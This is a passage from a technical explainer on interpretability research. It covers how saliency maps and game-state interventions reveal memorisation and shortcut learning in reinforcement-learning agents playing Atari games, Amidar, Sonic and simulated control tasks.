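The ball is bright in the saliency map after the shot, which shows that blurring can reveal the ball's influence when the output depends on the current frame. The reason for that influence is less clear. The critic's value estimate should depend on the ball, since a ball about to pass the opponent is worth a point. But the actor's moves can no longer affect the outcome, so its logits could vary with the ball without affecting the score.

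In a preliminary test of memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the LSTM's cell state, the vector that carries information between steps, by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The pattern was less clear in Space Invaders. They caution that the policy might be most sensitive to *any* disturbance just before the ball arrives. Disturbing the current frame's features by a similar amount would have helped to check this.

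Even without that problem, the result would not distinguish a stored ball path from a stored step count. Shrinking the whole state affects both, and either could matter most just before contact.

### Saliency for earlier frames

A more informative map would show which earlier frames affect the current output, and which parts of them. The gradient can provide this if the backward pass continues through the memory. Let yₙ be the output at step n, oₜ an earlier frame and hₜ the memory after that frame. The chain rule gives:

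∂yₙ/∂oₜ = (∂yₙ/∂hₙ) (∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁) … (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) (∂hₜ/∂oₜ)

The last factor describes how the frame changed the memory on arrival. The middle factors describe how much of that change survived each later step, and the first describes how the surviving change affects the output. For example, if the memory is a single number that keeps 90% of its value at each step, a frame's influence falls to 35% of its initial level after ten steps and to 0.5% after 50.

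Rosynski and colleagues drew one such map, for a screen nine frames back. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a measurement over whole episodes. Its benchmark has ten simple games, each in two versions with the same underlying mechanics. One version shows everything the player needs, and the other hides part of it. In the harder version of Breakout, for instance, the ball disappears.

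Their measure, *recall density*, gives each frame its share of the total gradient:

δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂oₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂oᵢ‖₁

Q(n, a) is the Q-value of action a at the last step considered, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values over all pixels. If three frames have gradient totals of 1, 1 and 2, their densities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. To compare episodes of different lengths, Wang, He and colleagues express time as a fraction of the episode and average over many episodes.

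In the fully visible games, the true value of a state depends only on the current screen, so nearly all the density should be at the end of the episode. Instead, the first two thirds of the episode significantly influenced the Q-values in every game and with all seven memory designs tested, even though the networks had a connection that bypassed the memory. Wang, He and colleagues call this effect *value smearing*.

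Adding noise to one past frame altered an agent's Q-values and preferred action long afterwards, as did shuffling the first few frames of an episode. Each shuffled frame was familiar on its own, so the convolutional layers had nothing unusual to process and the effect had to come from memory.

Smearing may be a kind of memorisation. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the networks may have overfitted to the sequences of screens that their own policies produce. Such an agent could misjudge a familiar screen if it reached that screen through a different sequence.

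The score does not reveal these differences in how agents use memory. Wang, He and colleagues split an agent's score on the partly hidden game into three parts:

score = (score without memory, full view) + (memory bias) − (observability gap)

The memory bias is the change in score from adding memory when everything is visible. The observability gap is the score the agent with memory loses when part of the game is hidden. Two of the memory designs, GDN and MinGRU, scored 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1 when part of the game was hidden. GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller, which suggests it reconstructed the hidden state better, but its bias was 0.091 lower, which cancelled the advantage.

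Because of smearing, a highlight on an old frame would not show that the Pong agent needed that frame. A highlight that followed the ball across several frames and stood out from the rest of each screen would be stronger evidence for the memory explanation. POPGym Arcade does not include Pong, so its results do not test the kill-shot agent directly.

### What the map would show for a step counter

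If an agent only counts steps, nothing on the screen affects its count, and the gradient is zero for every pixel in every frame. The chain rule leads to different predictions for agents that time their shots in different ways:

| How the agent times its shot | Map of the latest frame | Maps of earlier frames |
|---|---|---|
| Counts steps from the start of the episode | Blank | Blank |
| Counts steps from each serve | Blank | The ball when it is served |
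| Remembers the ball's path | The agent's paddle, and perhaps a faint ball | The ball along its recent path |

The map that Greydanus and colleagues published fits the last row best, although an agent could also combine a step count with a check on its paddle.

The size of the raw gradient, not recall density, is the right measure for finding a counter. Recall density divides by the total gradient, so totals of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002 give the same densities as 1, 1 and 2. Tiny leftover gradients would therefore look like normal use of memory.

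The saliency map could also fail to highlight the serve even if the agent counts from it. If the agent's memory registers the serve as an all-or-nothing event, slightly changing the ball's brightness has no effect, much as a small change to the input of an inactive ReLU leaves its output at zero. Removing the ball from the serve frame would be a better test.

Saliency maps of earlier frames could distinguish counting from tracking the ball, but they could not show whether the tracking would work in new situations. An agent that had memorised a response to each familiar ball path would also have highlights along the path. A researcher could test for this by moving the ball onto a new path when it is halfway to the agent's paddle. An agent that counts would still move to the old position, one with memorised responses might respond wrongly, and one that responds to the ball's actual movement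 would follow it.

### Agents that follow the opponent's paddle

The best evidence that Pong agents overfit to their opponent comes from changing how the opponent behaves. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents can locate the ball from the opponent's paddle, which follows it with a slight delay, and that convolutional agents fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. They note that the ball flickers on screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

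The saliency maps of the PPO and DQN agents marked the ball and both paddles but did not reveal the shortcut, in which the agent lines up its own paddle with the opponent's. A saliency map scores each object's influence separately, so it does not show how the agent combines the objects.

These agents had no recurrent memory, so they had to find the ball, or a substitute for it, in their four stacked input frames. The kill-shot agent had an LSTM, and its saliency map highlighted neither the ball nor the opponent. One would expect this difference if the LSTM stored the ball's path, although the agents also differed in how they were trained.

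Blüml and colleagues measured the effect of the gentler change, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. To make this "lazy enemy" version of Pong, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball is moving towards the agent, their HackAtari tool freezes the opponent's paddle by repeatedly resetting its vertical position to the previous value.

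The change should make the game easier, if anything, because the opponent cannot move into position early. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle will move to the height where the opponent hit the ball, and will miss unless the ball arrives at about that height.

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. Blüml and colleagues give the average of the middle half of each agent's scores, based on 30 episodes and three random seeds. To measure the change, they first subtract the score of random play, R, from the score M:

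change = [ (M_modified − R_modified) − (M_original − R_original) ] / | M_original − R_original |

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. A change of −100% means that the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play. The percentages below apply the formula to the published scores:

| Player | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
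| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| Human players | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

C51, i-DQN and MDQN are later variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

The PPO agent with object masks received images with the background removed but the opponent's paddle still visible. It kept most of its score when the paddle froze. This result makes it less likely that the other agents failed only because the frozen paddle looked unfamiliar. It also shows that training in normal Pong does not always make an agent rely heavily on the opponent.

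IMPALA's small drop is harder to interpret. Blüml and colleagues think its training method is probably why it holds up better across their modified games. In Pong, it also played worse than most of the others to begin with, and its confidence intervals in the two versions overlap.

The human comparison is weak for Pong. At least eight people played each game, with only 10 to 15 minutes of practice. They lost heavily in normal Pong, scoring about the same as PPO did against the lazy opponent. Their 55% gain against the lazy opponent was only three points on a very low base, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The scores suggest that the lazy opponent is no harder for beginners, but they do not show how a skilled player would adapt.

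### Winning shots without seeing the opponent

The decision-tree agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained without the opponent in its object list also bears on the kill shot. It could not lure the opponent or react to its position, so it had to rely on the ball, but it still played well by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

A repeated winning shot is weak evidence of a memorised policy, because any agent that trains against one fixed opponent is rewarded for finding that opponent's weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. Greydanus and colleagues may be right that their agent had overfitted to its opponent in this sense, since the same shot might fail against a faster opponent. But the agent could still have been tracking the ball closely to play the shot.

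### The same test in other games

A drop in score on a modified game can have several causes. Selected results from Blüml and colleagues show how much depends on the modification:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
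| Breakout, ball and paddle recoloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The clearest case is Freeway, where PPO lost about three quarters of its score when the cars were stopped, even though stopping them makes the crossing trivial. Its policy had come to depend on moving traffic in some way, but the score does not show how.

In Seaquest and Kangaroo, the modification also removes a source of the agents' points. An agent that scores only by shooting will get nothing once there is nothing to shoot, however well it responds to the screen. The agents' zero scores show that they had no other way to earn points. Human players did much better without enemies in Seaquest, where the remaining points come from rescuing divers. The modification is a useful test for a narrow habit like the one Rosynski and colleagues described, but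 it cannot show whether an agent failed to see the divers or had never learned what to do with them.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues note that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more in total. When they added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their decision-tree agents completed the level. The original agents had learned to do what the score rewarded, so their failure without monkeys is not good evidence of memorisation.

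The Breakout change does not alter the rules or any source of points. PPO's score was unaffected when only the bricks turned red (413, compared with 391 normally), but it collapsed when the ball and paddle turned red. PPO therefore depended on how the ball and paddle looked in training. A saliency map that marked both objects in the normal game would not have predicted this, because it shows that the objects matter but not which of their properties the agent needs.

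## Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout and Amidar: changing the game to test the map

Blüml and colleagues recount how Delfosse and colleagues exposed a shortcut in Pong that ordinary saliency maps had not revealed. Researchers can also start from what a picture suggests about an agent, then change the game to check it. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) did this on a small scale in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, with agents that seemed to have memorised Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

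### A Q-network whose memory can be drawn

A saliency map explains one output for one screen. Annasamy and Sycara wanted pictures that would describe the policy as a whole, so they built a Q-network with an internal memory that they could turn back into images. They called it i-DQN, for "interpretable DQN". (The i-DQN in the Pong results is a different network.)

The convolutional layers reduce four stacked frames to an embedding h, a list of 256 numbers. For each action, the network also learns 20 keys, which are lists of the same length. Each key kᵢ has a value vᵢ, drawn at random between −25 and 25 before training and then fixed. The network compares the embedding with an action's keys and turns the matches into attention weights that add up to 1:

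wᵢ = exp(h · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · kⱼ)

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

If the agent assigns a screen a weight of 0.9 on a key with a value of 25 and 0.1 on a key with a value of −5, the Q-value is 22. A key for "right" with a value of 25 therefore represents the screens on which the agent expects a return of 25 from moving right.

To make the keys visible, Annasamy and Sycara trained a decoder to redraw each screen from its embedding, then fed the keys to the decoder. Giving the decoder's accuracy more weight in training produced better pictures but cut the Ms. Pac-Man score by about 45%. With the weight they chose, the agent averaged 6,132 points after 10 million frames, compared with 2,251 for their double DQN.

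In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures showed yellow blobs at many places in the maze. Annasamy and Sycara hypothesised that the blobs were positions of Pac-Man that the agent had memorised, each linked to an action, which would be a lookup policy. The Space Invaders pictures seemed to show particular combinations of gun and alien positions.

The pictures are uncertain evidence, because the decoder never saw a key during training. To check them, Annasamy and Sycara compared each game screen with the pictures and worked out which action the best matches implied. That action agreed with the agent's choice at most 31% of the time. They put chance at about 11%, since there are nine actions, but three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's choices, so always guessing the most common one would be right at least 21% of the time.

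They also merged several training screens into one, so that Pac-Man appeared in several places at once. The network responded strongly for all four actions they examined, and the saliency map for each action highlighted almost the same region as before. This is consistent with the agent linking separate positions to separate actions. But the merged screen could never occur in the game, so the result is weak evidence about actual play.

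### The extra pellet and the inverted formation

Annasamy and Sycara then tested the agent in situations it had not met. In Ms. Pac-Man, they left an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat it and repeated its earlier actions. Its attention weights showed high confidence at first, which they took as a sign that the embedding had probably not captured the pellet.

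In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangular formation of aliens. When the triangle was upside down, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear it.

The main text gives one example for each game. The supplement adds a few more for Ms. Pac-Man, including one with a double DQN agent, so the problem was not confined to the new architecture. A person had to create each example by playing the game into the new situation, because Gym did not give access to the game state. Annasamy and Sycara do not report how many situations they tried or how often the agent coped, so we can't tell from these examples how often the agents failed in this way.

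The examples also fit more than one form of memorisation. An agent that replayed a fixed action sequence would miss the pellet, and so would one that chose its action only from Pac-Man's position. The supplement lists a v4 environment for Pong, and v4 environments have no sticky actions. If the other games used the same setting, a fixed route could have worked every time in training.

### How often researchers tested their claims

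Such tests were rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 90 papers that cited work on saliency methods. They found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence:

| Type of map | Claims | Claims with further experimental evidence | Claims that explain the agent's behaviour |
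|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian (gradient) | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Attention | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Object | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| All types | 46 | 3 | 40 |

Object saliency masks one whole object at a time with the background colour and measures how the output changes. Attention maps come from networks with a built-in attention mechanism.

Even the three tested claims did not start from ordinary saliency maps, judging by the passages that Atrey and colleagues quote. The Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders claims came from pictures of keys. The third is by Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, who generated Seaquest screens that would give each action a high Q-value. Many of these screens showed low oxygen, whichever action they were generated for, which suggested that the agent had not learned when to surface. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mostly from suffocation.

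The untested claims include all eight from Greydanus and colleagues' paper, including the interpretation of the Pong kill shot. Other claims would be hard to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would disprove this. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues, who were trying to make saliency maps a more systematic tool, still described such interpretations as rarely tested.

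Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for these claims:

X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B

X is a set of objects or other features that a person can recognise, R is what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and B is what the agent does over many frames. The kill-shot claim might become "The agent's paddle is salient, so the agent has learned a fixed series of moves, resulting in the same shot whatever path the ball takes." A researcher could test this by changing the ball's path.

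### Changing the state behind the screen

The right change to the game depends on the claim. Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by what they alter:

| Intervention | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept being studied changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the game across a line of symmetry |
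| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the player |

A "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally changes other relevant things, as a clumsy hand might. For example, removing every enemy from Seaquest to test whether the agent notices divers would also remove the points for shooting enemies.

Most saliency methods distort the screen after the game has drawn it from its hidden state (the positions of the ball, the paddle and so on). The game would never draw a blurred ball, for example, so the network may respond to the strange image rather than to the loss of information about the ball.

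A game-state intervention changes the game's internal state, and the game then draws the screen from that state. If researchers move the ball, it still looks like a ball and bounces off the paddle from its new position. They can test a claim about a concept, such as a tunnel through the bricks, by moving the whole tunnel. They can also let the game continue and see what the agent does over hundreds of steps, whereas a saliency map describes the agent's output at one moment.

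An agent may respond badly to a changed game only because the screen is unfamiliar, as with the hidden opponent in Pong. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, such as the Pong agent with the kill shot, because these agents can remember earlier screens.

For their own experiments, they used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state researchers can edit. They trained feedforward agents on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million iterations with A2C, an actor-critic method closely related to A3C. They drew Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps for each agent, and measured an object's saliency as the average within a box around it.

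### The tunnel in Breakout

A well-known strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball above the bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and several researchers have taken this as evidence that agents aim for it. They usually argue that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves its paddle to hit the ball there.

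Atrey and colleagues took a Breakout frame in which the saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, then shifted the bricks sideways. They expected the tunnel's saliency to stay about the same, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have explained this. To check, they moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, and in another test they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. The original saliency pattern did not return in either case.

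The reflected game poses the same problem with left and right swapped, so an agent with a general concept of a tunnel should treat both versions alike. Judging by the saliency maps, this agent's response to tunnels depended on where they were, as we would expect if it had learned only about the tunnels it usually dug.

The agent may still have aimed at tunnels in familiar places. The study measured saliency but not where the agent then sent the ball. A behavioural test would check whether the probabilities of "left" and "right" swap when the screen is reflected, and whether the agent returns the ball towards the new tunnel.

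### The score display in Amidar

The Amidar experiment is the most directly relevant to memorisation. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player moves along a grid of lines, earns points the first time they cover each line segment, and has to avoid enemies. The displayed score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player.

The score rises as the player covers new segments, so in a deterministic game an agent that always takes the same route will have the same score at the same point each time. A feedforward agent could use the score to find its place and look up the next move. Atrey and colleagues proposed this explanation, along with the simpler one that the agent associates a rising score with more reward. Zahavy and colleagues had raised a related concern about Breakout, where the second wall of bricks differs from the first only in the score, and suggested training an agent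 without the score pixels. A similar question applies to the score and timer for agents trained on Sonic levels.

To test the idea, Atrey and colleagues changed the score shown on the screen in four ways without changing the points the agent earned. They ran each version 50 times and looked at the first 1,000 steps. Reward differed from normal under all four changes, typically because the agent died early. The size of the loss varied, and they link degraded performance particularly to the changes that put the displayed scores out of order. But the saliency of the score display stayed close to its normal pattern throughout.

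They then measured whether saliency and reward changed together. At each step, they subtracted the normal reward from the reward in the altered game, did the same for saliency, and calculated the correlation between the two differences:

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
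| Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000, then lowered by 1 to 20 at each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The four correlations for object saliency are weak, ranging from 0.041 to 0.274. Squaring the largest gives 0.075, so changes in saliency account for at most 7.5% of the variation in the reward difference. The main text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them, which means that most differ significantly from zero.

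Even this weak correlation may come partly from how the researchers handled deaths. When an agent died, they set its saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward. A death in the altered game therefore lowers both saliency and reward relative to the normal game, which can produce a positive correlation even if the two were unrelated while the agent was alive.

### What the lost reward shows

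Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps went with different amounts of reward. However, the loss of reward is good evidence that the agent relied on the number on the screen, as the map had indicated. The number has no effect on the rules, so an agent that ignored it should have earned about as much as before.

This result is weaker evidence that the agent used the score as an index into a lookup table. Unexpected digits could disrupt the network in other ways, especially a score of 3,000 at the start of a game. If the agent relied only on the score as an index, freezing it should be very harmful, because the agent would never find the next entry. If scores that jumped around did more damage than a frozen one, as the paper's wording suggests, the agent probably also used other features, such as its position, to find its place.

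A sharper test would show the agent a score from another point on its usual route. The lookup hypothesis predicts that the agent would tend to mistakenly choose the move that normally goes with that score. An agent that was merely confused by the mismatch would have no particular reason to choose that move.

### Whether saliency should follow reward

A defender of saliency maps could reply that they measure sensitivity, and that sensitivity need not rise or fall with reward. Suppose an agent reads the score to choose between left and right, and erasing the display makes both logits zero:

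| Display | Logits (left, right) | Saliency of the display | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | (−1, 1) | 1 | Right |
| Wrong score | (1, −1) | 1 | Left |

The saliency values use Greydanus and colleagues' formula. The display is equally salient in both rows because the agent relies on it equally, but in the second row the agent goes the wrong way. An agent that depended on the score could therefore produce the steady saliency and falling reward that Atrey and colleagues observed. On this view, the low correlations are not evidence that the maps were inaccurate.

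Reward also builds up over many steps. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a saliency map explains an action only by features of the current input, but an agent may act because of its past or a goal it has yet to reach. Huber and colleagues say that maps for agents are hard to evaluate because each decision is part of a wider policy.

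The reply is sound, but it limits what a developer can conclude from a map. If saliency is only sensitivity, a bright score display shows that the agent uses the score in some way at that moment, but not whether the score is an index, a sign of approaching reward or a distraction. The developer could not use its brightness to predict which changes would make the agent fail. Of the 46 claims in the survey, 40 went beyond sensitivity to explain the agent's behaviour, so the criticism still applies to them.

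### Enemies near and far

In the maps, enemies close to the player seemed brighter. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured again. In the table of correlations, a negative number means that closer enemies were brighter:

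| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, ordinary play | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for about −0.03, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.35, which would be impossible for a correlation that large over 1,000 frames.

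Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance have no real relationship. This is a fair summary of the object saliency results, except for enemy 4. With perturbation saliency, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer during ordinary play, so the viewers' impression had some basis. The link mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something else, such as the player's location on the board, had affected both distance and saliency.

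Moving the enemies produced less evidence than ordinary play. Judging by the published correlation and p-value, the perturbation result for enemy 2 is based on about 115 measurements. With a sample that size, a test would fail to detect a true correlation of −0.2 about 40% of the time. Enemy 1 was salient more often, so there was more data for it, and it still showed a weak correlation (p = 0.01).

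Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger. Players and enemies in Amidar have to follow the lines, so an enemy two squares away may be on another track or heading away. A responsive agent could reasonably ignore it and respond to a more distant enemy on its path.

An agent could also avoid Amidar's enemies without watching them, because they move on a fixed schedule. A route that was safe once will be safe again if the agent repeats it with the same timing. A saliency map with faint enemies and a bright score would fit such an agent well. But the experiment measured only the enemies' saliency, not whether the agent ran into them after they moved.

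### Amidar agents in unfamiliar states

An overlapping team had already measured, without saliency maps, how Amidar agents behave when the game changes. Witty, Lee and colleagues trained dueling double DQN agents on their own editable version of the game and divided its states into three groups in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches in its normal play. *Off-policy* states are those a different player could reach. *Unreachable* states obey the game's rules but cannot arise from its normal start, such as a board with one segment already filled when play begins.

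An agent that performs well in on-policy states may only be repeating what it did in training. Unreachable states are a stricter test than off-policy ones, because the agent might have visited an off-policy state during training. To reach off-policy states, Witty and colleagues had the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game, or take over from a human player or another agent. They created unreachable states in five ways, each a small change made before play began.

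A low score after such a change could mean only that the game had become harder. Witty and colleagues therefore trained a separate benchmark agent on each altered version and compared its reward with the standard agent's reward in the normal game:

| Change before play begins | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the standard agent's normal reward |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
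| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player at a random place | 90% |

The standard agent did worst when some segments were already filled or the player started somewhere new. In one example, filling a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth. The benchmark agents did well in both versions, so added difficulty does not explain failures of this size. The result for removed enemies is harder to interpret. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, but even the agent trained on that version did badly.

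In its worst cases, the standard agent mostly stood still and often finished the episode without covering a single segment. This fits a particular kind of memorisation, a lookup policy with no suitable entry for the changed screen. When the only change is a filled segment, the player still starts in its usual place, so an agent replaying a fixed action sequence would set off as normal. An agent that stops must be responding to the changed screen, but badly. In the extra-pellet example in Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, the agent carried on as if nothing had changed.

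The network's last-layer activations support this interpretation. Witty and colleagues compared them with activations from training and found that the agent performed worst in the states where they differed most. But the agent overestimated its future reward in both off-policy and unreachable states, so a developer could not have relied on its value estimates to warn of poor performance.

More varied training helped. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions scored nearly twice as high as the standard agent in all five altered versions and when taking over from human players. It also did better in the normal game. Longer training raised the normal score but slightly reduced generalisation. Halving the fully connected layers improved generalisation.

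These results cannot confirm the lookup explanation for the agent whose score display was bright, because that agent was trained with A2C and the agents tested here with DQN. But a researcher could combine the two methods on a single agent by drawing its saliency map at the normal start, then filling each of the 88 segments in turn and recording which changes make the agent stop. The map would be of some use in predicting failure if filling the brightest segments stopped the agent more often than filling the dark ones.

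## Sonic and CoinRun: agents trained on a limited set of levels

Witty and colleagues had to alter Amidar to test their agents on unseen boards. In games with many levels, researchers can test agents on held-out levels instead and compare the generalisation gap with the saliency maps.

### The timer and scoreboard in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and tested them on 11 others. The agents earned reward for moving horizontally through a level and trained until they reached a reward of 5,000.

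Perturbation maps like those of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the agent advances, with the timer counting up and the scenery sliding backwards. Nobody had planted these cues, unlike the hint pixels in the Atari experiment.

Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000. The agent could have used the numbers to look up memorised moves, as with the score display in Amidar. The result shows that the scoreboard is enough for a memorised policy, but not that an agent that sees the whole screen uses it that way.

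Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training is a better test of that. Song and colleagues did this for both NatureCNN, the standard Atari network, and a deeper network first used with the IMPALA training method.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard covered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 10.6% |

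The increases are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. They support the saliency map, since removing something it highlighted improved the agents' performance on new levels.

However, the agents still earned far less on the test levels than the 5,000 they reached in training. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the test used several starting positions in each level, but the scoreboard probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. The agents could still see the clouds and textures, and they could also have memorised the layout of the training levels. A saliency map can therefore highlight a cue that is not the main reason an agent fails on other levels.

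### Observational overfitting

Song and colleagues call this problem *observational overfitting*. It occurs when an agent overfits to features of the observation that have nothing to do with how the game works underneath. To study it on its own, they keep the rules of a task fixed and change only how its state appears to the agent:

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here s is the underlying state, such as the positions of objects, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that look the same in every level, such as the player and the enemies. The function g_θ produces features specific to the level, such as its background, and h combines the two into one observation. Both f and g_θ depend on s, so an agent can learn to act on the features from either, but what it learns from g_θ does not generalize to other levels.

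A version with one number shows why training reward cannot reveal the difference. Suppose the agent has to cancel the state s by choosing the action −s. It observes two numbers, s and cs, where c is 1 in some levels and −1 in others. Its action is k₁s + k₂cs, and training sets the weights k₁ and k₂. If the only training level has c = 1, any weights that add up to −1 are perfect:

| Weights (k₁, k₂) | Action in the training level | Action in a level with c = −1 |
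|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −s | −s |
| (−½, −½) | −s | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −s | s |

The two inputs are identical in the training level, so gradient descent starting from zero always changes both weights by the same amount. It ends at the weights in the middle row, which make the agent do nothing in the other kind of level. Song and colleagues show more generally that gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part of the policy in a one-step control problem like this. If the agent were trained on both kinds of level, only the first row would be a perfect solution.

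A plain gradient map would be accurate here, because the derivatives of the action with respect to the two inputs are k₁ and k₂. The middle agent's map would be equally bright for both inputs. But the developer would still have to know which input carries over to other levels, which is easy to guess for a timer but harder for features such as walls or platform edges.

How much an agent memorises also depends on its network. In one synthetic task, Song and colleagues showed agents only the level-specific features, so the agents had to memorise levels to do well. NatureCNN memorised 30 levels but not 50, the IMPALA network memorised two but not five, and a larger IMPALA network could not memorise two. In their comparisons, the networks that memorised less also generalised better, even though they had more parameters.

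### Using the saliency map in training

If a saliency map can reveal that an agent relies on the background, training might also use the map to discourage that reliance. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) tried this with a method called SGQN in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*. SGQN computes a guided backpropagation map for a Q-value and keeps the brightest 2% or 5% of pixels, depending on the task. The resulting mask M is 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere.

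The mask enters training in two ways. A *consistency loss* compares the Q-value of the full screen with that of the masked screen, where ⊙ again means pixel-by-pixel multiplication:

L_C = average of [ Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a) ]²

Reducing this loss pushes the network to give the same Q-value when it is given only the pixels in the mask. The second addition is a prediction task in which the network is given an altered screen, for example one blended with an unrelated photograph, and has to predict the mask of the original screen from its internal features. To do this well, it must keep track of the important pixels despite the alteration.

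Bertoin and colleagues tested SGQN on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The agents trained with a fixed background. An "easy" test replaced the background with video, and a "hard" test also replaced the ground and removed the shadows. SGQN builds on SAC, the actor-critic method in the first row below. The scores are averages over the five tasks, and the last column is calculated from those averages.

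| Training method | Training scene | Easy test | Hard test | Hard test as share of training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 | 23% |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 | 46% |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 | 40% |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 | 80% |

Some of the improvement comes from better learning in general, since the training scores rose too. But SGQN also kept much more of its score when the scene changed. The best competing method averaged 468 on the hard test.

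### Whether the better scores validate the maps

These gains are only weak evidence that the maps correctly identified what the agent was using. The consistency loss trains the network to rely on whichever pixels the mask keeps, so a map that was wrong at first can become accurate later. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason for the earliest maps to mark pixels that matter for the true value.

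The photographs could explain much of the gain from mask prediction. SODA, an earlier method that also blends in photographs but does not use saliency maps, scored 836 on the easy test and 430 on the hard one. Mask prediction alone scored slightly lower on both tests.

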